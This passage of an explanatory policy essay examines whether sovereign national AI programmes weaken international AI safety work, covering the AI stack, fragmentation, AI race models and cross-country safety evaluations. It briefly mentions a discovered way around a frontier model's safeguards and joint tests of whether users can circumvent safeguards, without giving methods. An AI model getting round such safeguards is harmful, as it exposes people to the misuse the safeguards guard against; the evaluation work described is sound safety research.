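# Do separate national AI systems weaken international work on AI safety?

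## What sovereign AI means and what countries do together on safety

Sovereign AI is a state's effort to control how artificial intelligence is developed, operated and governed within its borders. The idea grew out of digital sovereignty, the view that governments should control digital technology because so much of a country's politics, economy and defence depends on it. *Sovereign AI in a Hybrid World* (Chavez, 2024) dates the present wave to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which many governments went beyond regulating AI and began to fund their own language models and supercomputers.

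Over the same years, a group of governments began working together on AI safety, which means finding out what advanced AI systems can do, how they fail, and how to keep them from doing serious harm. People disagree about whether building national AI systems weakens this work, and much of the disagreement arises because they use the same few words to mean different things.

### The layers of an AI service

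An AI service depends on energy, chips, data centres, data, models, applications and the people who build them. Writers on AI policy call these layers the AI stack. A country can be strong in one layer and have almost nothing in another. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies in Brussels, examines who holds each layer.

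The bottom layer of AI infrastructure is energy, along with the water that cools the machines and the minerals that go into them. Data centres need large amounts of steady, cheap power, and slow permits and crowded grids hold back new ones in established markets. Governments already use minerals as political leverage. China does about 90 per cent of the world's rare-earth processing and makes 98 per cent of its primary gallium. After the United States tightened its controls on chip exports in 2023, China restricted exports of gallium and germanium to the United States.

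In chips, American firms lead in design, Taiwan in advanced manufacturing and South Korea in memory, while Japan and the Netherlands supply chipmaking equipment. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines needed to make the most advanced chips. A failure at any of these stages can delay everyone further along the supply chain.

Data centres house the chips, and many users reach them through cloud platforms, which rent out computing power over the internet. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the leading platforms, and customers who have built on one find it costly to leave. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's AI computing power and China has 15 per cent.

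Data means the text, images and records from which a developer trains a model. English dominates the existing collections, so AI systems work markedly worse for speakers of Arabic, Thai or Punjabi (Frazier, 2025, *The Dangers of AI Sovereignty*). Models are the trained systems. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models, and only a small number of firms, mostly American and Chinese, can afford to train them. Applications put a model to use in a clinic, a tax office or a factory. Tanner and colleagues think most countries can realistically exercise sovereignty at this level, where local languages, laws and needs matter more. Every layer needs skilled people, who also cluster in the few institutions and firms that offer the pay and computing power.

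Tanner and colleagues conclude from this that hardly any country could own its whole stack. The study discloses that both of their institutes take money from large technology companies, which would lose business if governments stopped buying abroad. But readers don't have to take the conclusion on trust, because the concentration of lithography machines or gallium is easy to check. China comes closest to an exception. Tanner and colleagues rank it among the leaders in every layer, but its ranking in chips is based on design, and their own survey of the supply chain lists China as a maker of older generations of chips.

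### How much control, and what for

Frazier distinguishes strong sovereignty, where the whole AI stack is domestic, from weak sovereignty, where trusted allies may control some of it. When he wrote in April 2025, many countries had settled for weak sovereignty and relied on Nvidia's chips from the United States or on open Chinese models. He expected them to drift towards strong sovereignty, because dependence on foreigners becomes harder to defend as national power rests more on AI.

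One of Frazier's main pieces of evidence was a rule that the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It let 18 countries buy American AI chips more or less freely, capped sales to most others, and blocked almost all sales to 25 adversaries. The Trump administration revoked the rule that May, a month after his article appeared. The revocation weakens his case a little, but it did not remove the fear that Washington might one day cut off supply. In June 2026 Washington did so, for a frontier model rather than for chips.

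CSET's more detailed framework covers why a state wants sovereign AI and which layers of the technology it builds at home. It groups the motives into national interest, which covers security and prosperity; technological sovereignty, which covers control over sensitive data and freedom from foreign suppliers; and soft power, which covers influence abroad through standards and culture. CSET applied the framework to five countries and found that the main motive was national interest in the United States and China, technological sovereignty in France, and soft power in Singapore, while India combined all three. All five countries build some layers at home but not others, and CSET proposes the term "partial sovereignty" for what states do in practice.

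CSET's labels are rough. It files Singapore under soft power, yet Chavez quotes the Singaporean government on a "strategic need to develop sovereign capabilities" and reports that the team behind Singapore's language model worried about losing access to foreign models. Tanner and colleagues also say that some governments build AI to be heard when others negotiate standards, testing methods and terms of access. This motive matters a good deal for safety work, and CSET's labels only partly cover it.

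According to the memo *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, most states want the ability to choose, which it calls "AI agency". Few seek self-sufficiency, which experts widely regard as out of reach. In practice, a government negotiates assured access to foreign models and hardware, and keeps some domestic capacity in reserve, often a modified foreign model, in case that access fails. The memo also reports that many national plans lack clear funding and technical expertise. Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance wrote it with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after a workshop in June 2026. Its evidence is second-hand, since the workshop's participants were experts from civil society, industry and academia. The workshop's stated purpose was to inform American strategy. Even so, the national programmes support the memo's account fairly well.

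### Three national programmes

India's government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024 to pay for computing capacity, datasets, start-ups and safety frameworks. The models for Indian languages are domestic, including those from the firm Sarvam AI and the government-backed BharatGen, and so are the public identity and payment systems to which India is now adding AI. But much of the cloud computing comes from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and the processors come from Nvidia and AMD. Tanner and colleagues report that an Indian-designed chip should be ready in 2028 and that India is meanwhile buying from more suppliers, including the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

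The United Arab Emirates has taken a different approach with Stargate UAE, a planned campus of data centres that will draw several gigawatts. The campus uses Emirati money and energy, while American firms supply the chips and models and run the systems. An earlier deal, made in 2024 between Microsoft and G42, the country's main state-aligned AI company, shows that owning infrastructure can bring little control over it. G42 owns the physical infrastructure, but Microsoft operates it and is responsible for compliance under an agreement between the US and Emirati governments, so an American company makes many of the decisions on security and governance.

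France wants a "third way" between the American and Chinese AI stacks. Its best-known developer, Mistral AI, is building large data centres in Europe with Nvidia, and in November 2025 President Emmanuel Macron called for a European preference in public procurement. But according to CSET, France still gets its chips and other basic technology mostly from the United States.

None of the three comes near strong sovereignty, and earlier projects also fell short. Of the seven government-backed model projects that Chavez tabulated in November 2024, six ran on Nvidia chips; the exception was Japan's Fugaku-LLM, which used a Fujitsu processor. Singapore, Sweden and Taiwan had built at least some of their sovereign models on Llama, the open model of the American company Meta. CSET reports that the Chinese firm Zhipu AI sells foreign governments "sovereign LLM infrastructure", a package of Chinese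 models and hardware that the buyer hosts in its own country.

### Three kinds of fragmentation

Critics of sovereign AI fear fragmentation, the division of AI into national or bloc systems. The division can be in technology, in rules, or in who may have access. Tanner and colleagues warn of "AI islands" with incompatible standards and governance, which combines divisions in technology and rules. Frazier worries more about access, with research disappearing into national laboratories under strict security. A country can have one of these problems without the others.

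Technological fragmentation means that countries build on different chips, software and models. China has gone furthest, with chips from Huawei, its own cloud companies and its own developers. Yet many Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters and run and test the model without the developer's permission. CSET counts nine Chinese models among the ten best open ones. A foreign laboratory can examine an open-weight model whatever hardware its developer used.

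Rules are fragmented when the same product faces different legal requirements in different places. The European Union is the clearest example. It imports over 80 per cent of its technology stack, according to Tanner and colleagues, but has written its own AI Act, the most comprehensive AI law of any major jurisdiction. China requires developers to register their algorithms, and in the United States individual states make their own rules. In South Korea, by contrast, technology was moving away from that of other countries while rules moved closer to Europe's. In 2025 the government chose five teams to build domestic foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt, while its AI Basic Act followed the European law in sorting systems by risk.

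Fragmentation of access means that some people may use or examine a system and others may not, usually because of their nationality or location. The clearest example so far began on 12 June 2026. The American developer Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a version of its more powerful model Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, and the US government had learned of a way around those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order that barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic complied by switching the models off for all customers. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes the order as a licensing rule that required the company to get American permission before giving any foreign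 national access.

Americans, then, lost access for two weeks along with everyone else. Access began to differ by country on 26 June, when the government eased the restrictions on Mythos 5. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) reports that the government let "trusted" American organisations use the model, then lifted the controls altogether on 30 June. The chips, the models and the safety standards stayed the same throughout.

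Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that a member of the House of Lords asked whether reliance on American companies had become a national security weakness, and the minister replied that Britain needed sovereign AI capabilities. In this case, the suspension added to the demand for separate technology, rather than resulting from it.

### What countries do together

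International work on AI safety comes in four main kinds. Evaluation is structured testing of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. It becomes international when laboratories in several countries test the same model or agree on a method. Research is work on understanding models and making them safer, and it spreads between countries through people, papers and code. Standards are written technical requirements, which bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization agree on and which laws can then refer to, as the AI Act does. Incident reporting means sharing information about events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so that other countries can guard against a repeat.

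Each kind of fragmentation should hurt some of this work more than the rest. An outside evaluator can do little with a closed model it isn't allowed to access, and a common standard is of limited use to a company if every country attaches different legal requirements to it. Two countries that use different chips might still exchange incident reports easily.

Governments do most of their joint work on AI evaluation through AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced AI and study its risks. The main group of these institutes is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which started in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China, India and the United Arab Emirates are not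 members. The membership of France and South Korea suggests that a government can fund sovereign models and still take part, though membership alone is weak evidence of how much a member shares.

The Network took its present name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. The announcement from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to evolving priorities and the pace of AI development. The Trump administration had already dropped "safety" from the name of the American institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The institute's consortium of some 280 organisations also dropped the word in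 May 2026, the article reports.

The Network aims to get its members to measure AI in ways that others can understand and compare. Besides running joint tests, it completed its first guidance on best practice in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises the guidance. It advises independent evaluators to define what a test is for, choose suitable benchmarks, record the settings and scoring so that others can compare results, and try hard enough to draw out a model's abilities that the test doesn't understate them. The guidance complements existing American guidance. Members plan to work next on AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence.

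### The claim and the answer to it

Critics of sovereign AI claim that when countries build separate systems, write separate rules and close their models to one another, each country sees only part of a danger that crosses all their borders. They add that national projects take money, people and trust away from the testing, research, standards and incident reporting that every country relies on.

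Defenders of sovereign AI answer that countries never shared this work equally, because a few companies and two governments held most of the computing power and the best models from the start. They argue that a country without its own AI capacity cooperates on terms that others set and can withdraw, and that it needs some capacity before it can check others' results or refuse a bad deal.

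## The argument that separate national systems weaken safety work

Critics of sovereign AI argue that when governments treat AI as a national asset, they restrict research under security rules and give their own projects the people and money that shared work would have used. Countries then trust each other less and eventually start to race. The critics say this weakens safety work at each stage, because outsiders see less of what a country is building and have less to contribute.

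Frazier gives the most complete version of the argument. Omaar's *AI Sovereignty Makes Everyone Weaker*, written for the think tank Center for Data Innovation, concentrates on duplicated effort and lost trust. The Policy Center for the New South's *Internationally Fragmented Data Could Lead to Geopolitically Antagonistic AI* (2026) starts from data laws. None of the three is mainly about safety. Frazier worries that civilian uses of AI such as medicine will suffer, Omaar wants America and its allies to stay ahead of China, and the Policy Center for the New South worries that national data will produce hostile models. Their reasoning applies fairly naturally to safety work, but their evidence is about other things.

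### The chain, step by step

The best-supported step in the argument is that governments now treat AI as a national asset. Frazier points to the Paris summit of February 2025, where French officials spent much of the event promoting Mistral and courting investors, while the earlier summits in Britain and South Korea had emphasised safety and shared rules. Omaar quotes Britain's plan for public computing power, which promises better market access to a service that is located in Britain and fits national goals, even when a foreign-based rival is equally secure and capable.

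There is less evidence for the part of the argument about security rules. Frazier gives no example of safety research that has already disappeared into secure national laboratories. There is some support from medicine. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?* summarises a study of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, the American funder of medical research. In the fields the investigations affected most, both the United States and China published less in 2019 and 2020 than the rest of the world. Scientists said in interviews that they had become reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese partners.

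A dispute over NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, shows that a mistaken security rule can damage trust and divert money within days. In March 2026 the organisers' handbook linked to an American sanctions list that was much broader than the law required. The rule appeared to exclude Chinese companies such as Huawei, as well as their collaborators. NeurIPS (2026) corrected the link, apologised and blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers. But the China Association for Science and Technology, in its *Statement* (2026), had already moved its funding for the conference to domestic meetings and to foreign ones that it considered fair to Chinese scholars. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the association kept its position after the apology. No sovereign AI project was involved, however, so the case is weak evidence against separate national systems.

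Frazier and Omaar both assert, rather than demonstrate, that separate national systems divide talent and money. Frazier expects national projects to drain people, computing power and funds from open research, and Omaar expects "a scattering of isolated efforts". Neither counts the researchers who moved or the duplicate tests that two countries each paid for. The claim is plausible where specialists are scarce, but a national programme can also train people who would not otherwise have become specialists, and India's programme pays for safety work as well as models.

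Figures on joint publication are inconclusive about whether separate national systems weaken safety work. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) reports that the international share of machine-learning papers fell between 2020 and 2024, and links the fall to reduced collaboration between China and the United States. But *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields examined, by 2.7 percentage points in engineering and 17.3 in psychology. Security policy in a few sensitive fields can't easily explain such a broad decline. When a country's own research grows quickly, the foreign share can shrink even if the number of joint papers holds steady.

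Most of the argument about trust comes from a brief by the Policy Center for the New South, which documents how data laws differ. The European Union restricts transfers of personal data abroad, China requires official approval before sensitive data leaves the country, and the United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law but limits bulk transfers to countries such as China and Russia. The brief then argues, without comparing the output of any two models, that models trained on nationally approved data could repeat national prejudices, which could make the people who rely on them more suspicious of foreigners and less willing to cooperate.

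Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, draws a more direct mechanism from experiments based on climate change, in which players pay into a common fund to avoid a catastrophe. When players don't know where the threshold for catastrophe lies, they stop paying enough, even though they understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. Mengesha argues that AI developers are in a similar position because they disagree about which risks are unacceptable and can't see how others would respond. Closed national programmes would presumably make this worse, but the experiments didn't involve AI developers or governments.

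Frazier calls the last step, in which states race, a "self-fulfilling prophecy" because each country helps to create a hostile world by preparing for one. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would leave less time for safety research, divert money from it and encourage secrecy. These are arguments rather than findings, and the more careful work on racing is mathematical.

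### How far a safety test carries over

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that ten states each run their own AI system. A test for some dangerous ability costs 10 to build. The state that builds the test for its own system gains 3 from it, so no state will pay for it alone. Each of the other nine gains 3s, where s is the share of the test's value that carries over to a different system. The total gain is

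3 + 9 × 3s = 3(1 + 9s).

Joint funding is worthwhile when the ten states' combined gain exceeds 10, which happens when s is above 7/27, or about 0.26. If the test works equally well everywhere, s is 1 and the combined gain is 30. If s is 0.2, the combined gain is 8.4, which is too little to justify building the test.

Just above the threshold, the states would still have to negotiate how to split the cost. At s = 0.3 the total gain is 11.1, but nine of the states gain only 0.9 each and would refuse to pay an equal share of 1. The state whose system the test fits best would have to pay at least 1.9. Every state would accept an equal share once s reaches a third.

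Separation can cause a different harm, wasted spending, when the test is valuable enough for each state to build alone. Suppose it is worth 12 to each state instead of 3. Ten states acting separately would then spend 100 in total. If s is 1, a single test costing 10 would have given them all the same benefit, so the other 90 is wasted. Nothing is wasted if s is 0, because each state needed its own test anyway.

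A good deal therefore depends on s, which probably varies with the kind of test. Different chips should have little effect on a test that scores a model's answers to questions. Different languages matter more, and a method for reading a model's internal workings may need rebuilding for each design. Secrecy can reduce s to zero even when two systems are almost identical, because a state gains nothing from a test it isn't allowed to see. On this reasoning, the critics should worry more about secrecy than about separate hardware. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) names risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some methods of verification as areas where even competitors gain from working together. This list reflects the judgement of a group of researchers and does not measure s.

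### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the standard model of an AI race. In the model, n teams each try to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability, uniformly distributed between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI works equals the winner's safety level. If the AI doesn't work, it causes a disaster that hurts everyone.

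A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity toward its rivals. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more the race depends on skill, and the less a team can get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions.

The simplest case is one where no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same level of safety, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team reduces its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth the enmity e times the level of safety. But the cut also adds a risk of disaster to the races the team would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level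 of μ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ is at least en. More teams and more enmity both raise this probability.

Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. For μ = 4 and e = 1, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
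| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.20 |
| Only its own capability | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Every team's capability | 0.23 | 0.45 |

Going from two teams to five makes the race more dangerous in every row, as critics of sovereign AI would expect. But extra teams can make the race safer when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. At μ = 6 and e = 0.5, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to about 0.5 per cent with five. In that situation only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

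Down the table's columns, risk rises as teams learn more about each other, which gives the critics less support. A leader that knows a rival is close behind will cut its precautions to stay ahead, whereas a strong team that doesn't know its rivals' progress assumes that it is probably ahead and can be careful. Joint testing can reveal this information, since a good test of what a model can do also shows how far its developer has got. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

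Later work limits this result a good deal. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, apply the model to two states and add luck. In the original model, the highest score always wins. In their version, a parameter m sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning, and the original is the case where m is infinite. In their main illustration, openness about capabilities is more dangerous than secrecy only when m is above about 6. At m = 6, a performance lead of 0.1, on a scale where capability runs from 0 to 1.44, gives the leader about a 65 per cent chance of winning. When m is lower, openness is safer because states often discover that they are too far apart for a race to be worthwhile, and those that are close gain less by cutting corners on safety.

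Emery-Xu and colleagues use the Cold War to illustrate how information about a rival can either slow a race or speed it up. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile programme, and the US Air Force believed that hundreds of Soviet missiles might be ready by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. By the time it learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4, so better information might have prevented that buildup. In contrast, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed the Americans that a rival was close, and they hurried to catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one historical case for each combination of gap and secrecy, so the cases illustrate their model but don't really test it.

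*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes newer work by Fudenberg and Koh that also supports openness. They model two firms deciding how fast to advance when either could cause a disaster for both, and find that hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a slower pace. The firms can respond to each other over time, as governments do, so this model is probably a better guide to an agreement between governments than Armstrong's, in which teams choose only once. Either way, a government that fears a race could share its safety tests and methods for fixing faults while keeping its model's scores private.

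It is also unclear how many national programmes count as teams. Most sovereign projects adapt foreign models or serve local languages, and have no prospect of building the first transformative AI. They add to the number of teams only if their governments try to reach the frontier. But a country can still cause harm without winning the race. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's precautions also matter, and states cut safety further because each bears the burden of its own caution while everyone shares the benefit.

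A new national programme might make the race safer. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total, more of it goes to speed. But a cautious public project can improve the outcome in some conditions. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) explains that such a project would offer a safer route to the technology and encourage private rivals to slow down. The effect of a national programme therefore depends on the government's priorities as well as its entry, and a programme promoted on national prestige is unlikely to be cautious.

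### Does distrust cause both?

Countries that distrust each other will want separate AI systems, and they will also share less safety work. Separation and weak cooperation would then appear together even if neither caused the other.

Research on science generally provides decent evidence for this argument. In *Building a Wall Around Science*, Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) studied the effects of tension between the United States and China. They found that scientists in China cited American research less often and that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8 to 11 per cent less productive. Formal policy changes couldn't account for the whole pattern, which the researchers attribute to perceived hostility. Glennon says in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Hostile U.S.-China Relations Are Hurting Science* that both countries are now trying to be self-sufficient in science.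 The hostility seems to have both damaged the exchange of research and encouraged self-sufficiency.

Omaar's own evidence also suggests that distrust comes before the demand for sovereign AI. She cites a British government study in which some firms called for sovereign AI because they worried about American protectionism, access to cloud services and large providers' prices. Omaar describes a spiral in which each side's protectionism provokes the other's. This may well be right, but to support it she would also need cases in which a sovereign programme made another country less willing to cooperate.

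*Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) blames a different cause, the "small cliques" of states that write rules without including other countries. A country could join such a group while using entirely foreign technology. If exclusive groups or general distrust cause most of the harm to international safety work, persuading a government to cancel its national model would achieve very little.

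The objection is weaker for countries on good terms. If Canada and France, for example, shared less safety work once they had separate national programmes, the separation would be a more likely cause than distrust.

### One shared system can fail everywhere at once

Some defenders of sovereign AI make the opposite argument, that countries relying on the same few systems are all exposed to the same faults. The loss of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 affected customers everywhere at once.

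Whether separate systems are safer depends on how far the harm from a failure spreads. Suppose any system has a one in ten chance of a serious failure in a given year. If ten countries share one system, there is a one in ten chance that all of them suffer at once. If they run ten unrelated systems, the chance that all ten fail in the same year is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one fails is about 65 per cent. Ten systems are clearly better when a failure harms only the country where it happens, as when a tax office can't process claims. But when a failure harms everyone wherever it starts, as when a model helps someone make a dangerous pathogen, ten systems create more than six times the risk of a shared one. Safety researchers worry most about harms that cross borders, so critics of separate systems have the stronger argument on this point.

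The defenders' case also depends on the ten systems being unrelated, and real national systems rarely are. Countries that build on the same American chips and open models pay for separate projects but may still share the same weaknesses.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives some support to the defenders of separate systems. In its model of firms deciding when to release a product, a race to release too early becomes more likely as the firms' technologies become more alike. Variety may therefore reduce the pressure to release early as well as the number of shared faults, but the model describes companies, and governments may behave differently.

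### The value of independent evaluators

A more promising defence of national capacity is that one evaluator may notice what another misses. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that evaluators can reach different conclusions about the same model when they classify risks differently or use different benchmarks and tasks. These differences also make results harder to compare.

If each evaluator has a 30 per cent chance of missing a particular hazard, three evaluators working independently will all miss it 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027). If all three use the same method with the same blind spot, the chance is still 30 per cent, so the second and third evaluators add nothing. Real evaluators fall somewhere in between. If there is an even chance that the three share a blind spot, they all miss the hazard about 16 per cent of the time. Extra evaluators also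 raise more false alarms. If each wrongly reports a danger 10 per cent of the time, at least one of three independent evaluators will do so in 27 per cent of cases. Someone then has to compare their methods and work out who is right.

Ashton-Hart gives a reason to expect evaluators from different countries to have different blind spots. Models pick up the biases of the people who build and train them, so he thinks people from every culture and language should take part in testing. In the same article, he criticises sovereign data, arguing that national control can hinder the creation of the global datasets needed to reduce bias. These positions are compatible because a country can train its own evaluators, and give them computing power and a secure place to work, without closing off its data or building a rival model.

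But the benefit comes only if the evaluators examine the same system. When three countries each test their own model and deny the others access, each model gets one evaluator, and the chance of missing the hazard goes back to 0.3. National expertise therefore helps most when countries keep access open and exchange their results.

### What one would observe if the claim were true

If separate systems weaken safety work, a country's joint tests, shared research and incident reports should decline after its national programme begins, and decline more than those of countries with similar foreign relations but no such programme. The effect should be larger where a government tries to build the whole stack domestically than where it adapts a foreign model. It should also appear between friendly countries, so that France and South Korea, for instance, share less with the other members of the Network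 as their own models advance.

If separate national systems weaken safety work in these ways, the effects should also be observable. Safety specialists would move from shared projects to national programmes faster than those programmes trained new people. Tests built in one country would become less useful in others as systems diverged. Researchers could check this by running the same test on several national models. Countries would pay for tests that already existed elsewhere, and would be surprised by faults that another country had already found.

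If distrust rather than the national programmes causes the loss of cooperation, cooperation would usually fall before the programmes started, and it would fall just as far among countries that distrust each other but never built their own systems. Friendly countries with ambitious programmes would keep testing each other's models.

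## Whether test results from different countries can be compared

Countries benefit from each other's safety tests only if a score from one laboratory means much the same thing in another. The best evidence on this comes from three joint tests that members of the Network ran between November 2024 and July 2025, and from a later test by South Korea and Singapore. The institutes mainly wanted to compare methods, and the models they tested are now old, but the results still show how much a score can change when the model stays the same.

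### What goes into a score

An evaluation starts with a set of tasks and a particular version of a model. Companies that host the same model can run it differently, so its name isn't enough to identify what was tested. Some quantise it, storing its parameters less precisely to save memory, which can make it less capable. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the guidance that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in Seoul, therefore advises evaluators to record both the model's version and its host.

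The evaluator also writes the prompt, which may contain only instructions and a question, or may include several worked examples before the question. The evaluator can also ask the model to reason step by step before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). A model that does badly with one prompt may do well with another, so a poor score can reflect the prompt more than the model's ability.

Models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice of each token is, and evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model may use. If the limit is too low, the model can run out before it gives an answer. When the model works as an agent, the evaluator also chooses its tools and writes the scaffold, which is the software that carries out the agent's actions and returns the results to it.

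Evaluators then have to score the result. A program can check a number against the right answer, but a person or a second model, known as a judge, has to grade open-ended work. Evaluators must also decide how to count repeated attempts. A model that solves a task one time in five has an average success rate of 20 per cent, but if it gets ten independent attempts and any success counts, it solves the task 89 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Both figures are correct, but a hospital would want the first because it needs the model to work every time, while someone worried about hackers would want the second because a hacker can keep trying.

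### One model, different verdicts

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first joint test in October and November 2024, using Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives the scores each institute recorded for the model on two public benchmarks. GSM8K consists of grade-school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading, and includes questions that the text doesn't answer to see whether the model makes up an answer.

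| Benchmark | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
| SQuAD2.0, F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

If a regulator had required 92 per cent on GSM8K, the model would have failed on Singapore's first result and passed on the other two, though the institutes themselves didn't set a pass mark. Their methods looked almost identical. All three showed the model eight worked examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same examples.

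The institutes looked for the cause by exchanging code and logs and reading the model's answers together. They traced the gap to token limits and to output parsing, the step in which a program picks the final answer out of the model's reasoning. After the correction, Singapore's share of wrong answers fell from 10.1 to 3.8 per cent, so more than half of the model's apparent mistakes had come from the test.

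Singapore might have found the fault alone. The Network advises evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores and to investigate large differences. This comparison is easy with a benchmark as widely used as GSM8K. But a new or secret test, such as one that measures how much a model helps with biological weapons, may have no published score, so a second institute's result could be the only check.

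Some disagreement remained after the debugging. With a pass mark of 95.5 per cent, the model would still have failed in Britain and passed in the other two countries. Small differences like this determine whether a model passes when its score is close to the pass mark, so countries that want to share pass-or-fail results need to agree on a margin of error too.

The institutes' F1 scores on SQuAD2.0 differed by more than nine points. F1 measures both how much of the model's answer is right and how much of the right answer it gives. Britain used basic instructions and no examples, and Singapore added four examples. The Americans asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time refining more detailed instructions. A pass mark of 80 would again have produced different verdicts, and debugging couldn't have resolved the disagreement, because the institutes had made no mistakes and had measured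 different things. Britain's score is probably closer to what a casual user would get, and the American score to what a skilled user could get. The institutes found it more informative to report the range of scores across prompting methods than to choose one.

The American institute also ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the institute gave the reasoning examples in English for every language, so part of the gap may have come from the test. Members concluded that native speakers should help with future tests.

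### When the grader doesn't know the language

In the second joint test, prepared for the Paris summit of February 2025, members translated questions from three existing benchmarks and produced 6,000 new prompts. The test covered ten languages, including English. The prompts tested whether models would help with crime, reveal private information or infringe intellectual property, and whether users could get around their safeguards. Singapore ran them on two open-weight models, Mistral Large from France and Gemma 2 from the United States. An automated grader scored the answers, and each member then checked the languages its experts knew.

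According to the automated grades, the models behaved fairly similarly across languages. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2025) reports that human reviewers disagreed with the grader in several languages, especially those with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. An institute without speakers of those languages would have had little chance of noticing the disagreement, and would have concluded from the similar scores that the safeguards worked equally well everywhere.

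The reviewers were also an imperfect standard. Even within one language, they disagreed about what counted as an acceptable answer, and some languages had few reviewers and little cross-checking. The published results also came from a single run in each language. The full report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), includes the guidelines for translating prompts and grading answers, so other evaluators can test and improve them.

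Britain led a separate part of the exercise, which tested Mistral Large's hacking ability on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, and on an internal benchmark from France. Japan and South Korea supplied translations. This time the members agreed on prompts beforehand and used the same British software, Inspect, to run the tests and read the logs. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes says this saved time that had gone into reconciling results in the November test. It didn't measure the saving, but the claim is plausible because differences in prompts and parsing had caused much of the trouble in November.

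### Agents in nine languages

Members published the results of a third test, which covered AI agents, when they met in Vancouver in July 2025. The full report came out in January 2026. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's two parts. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity.

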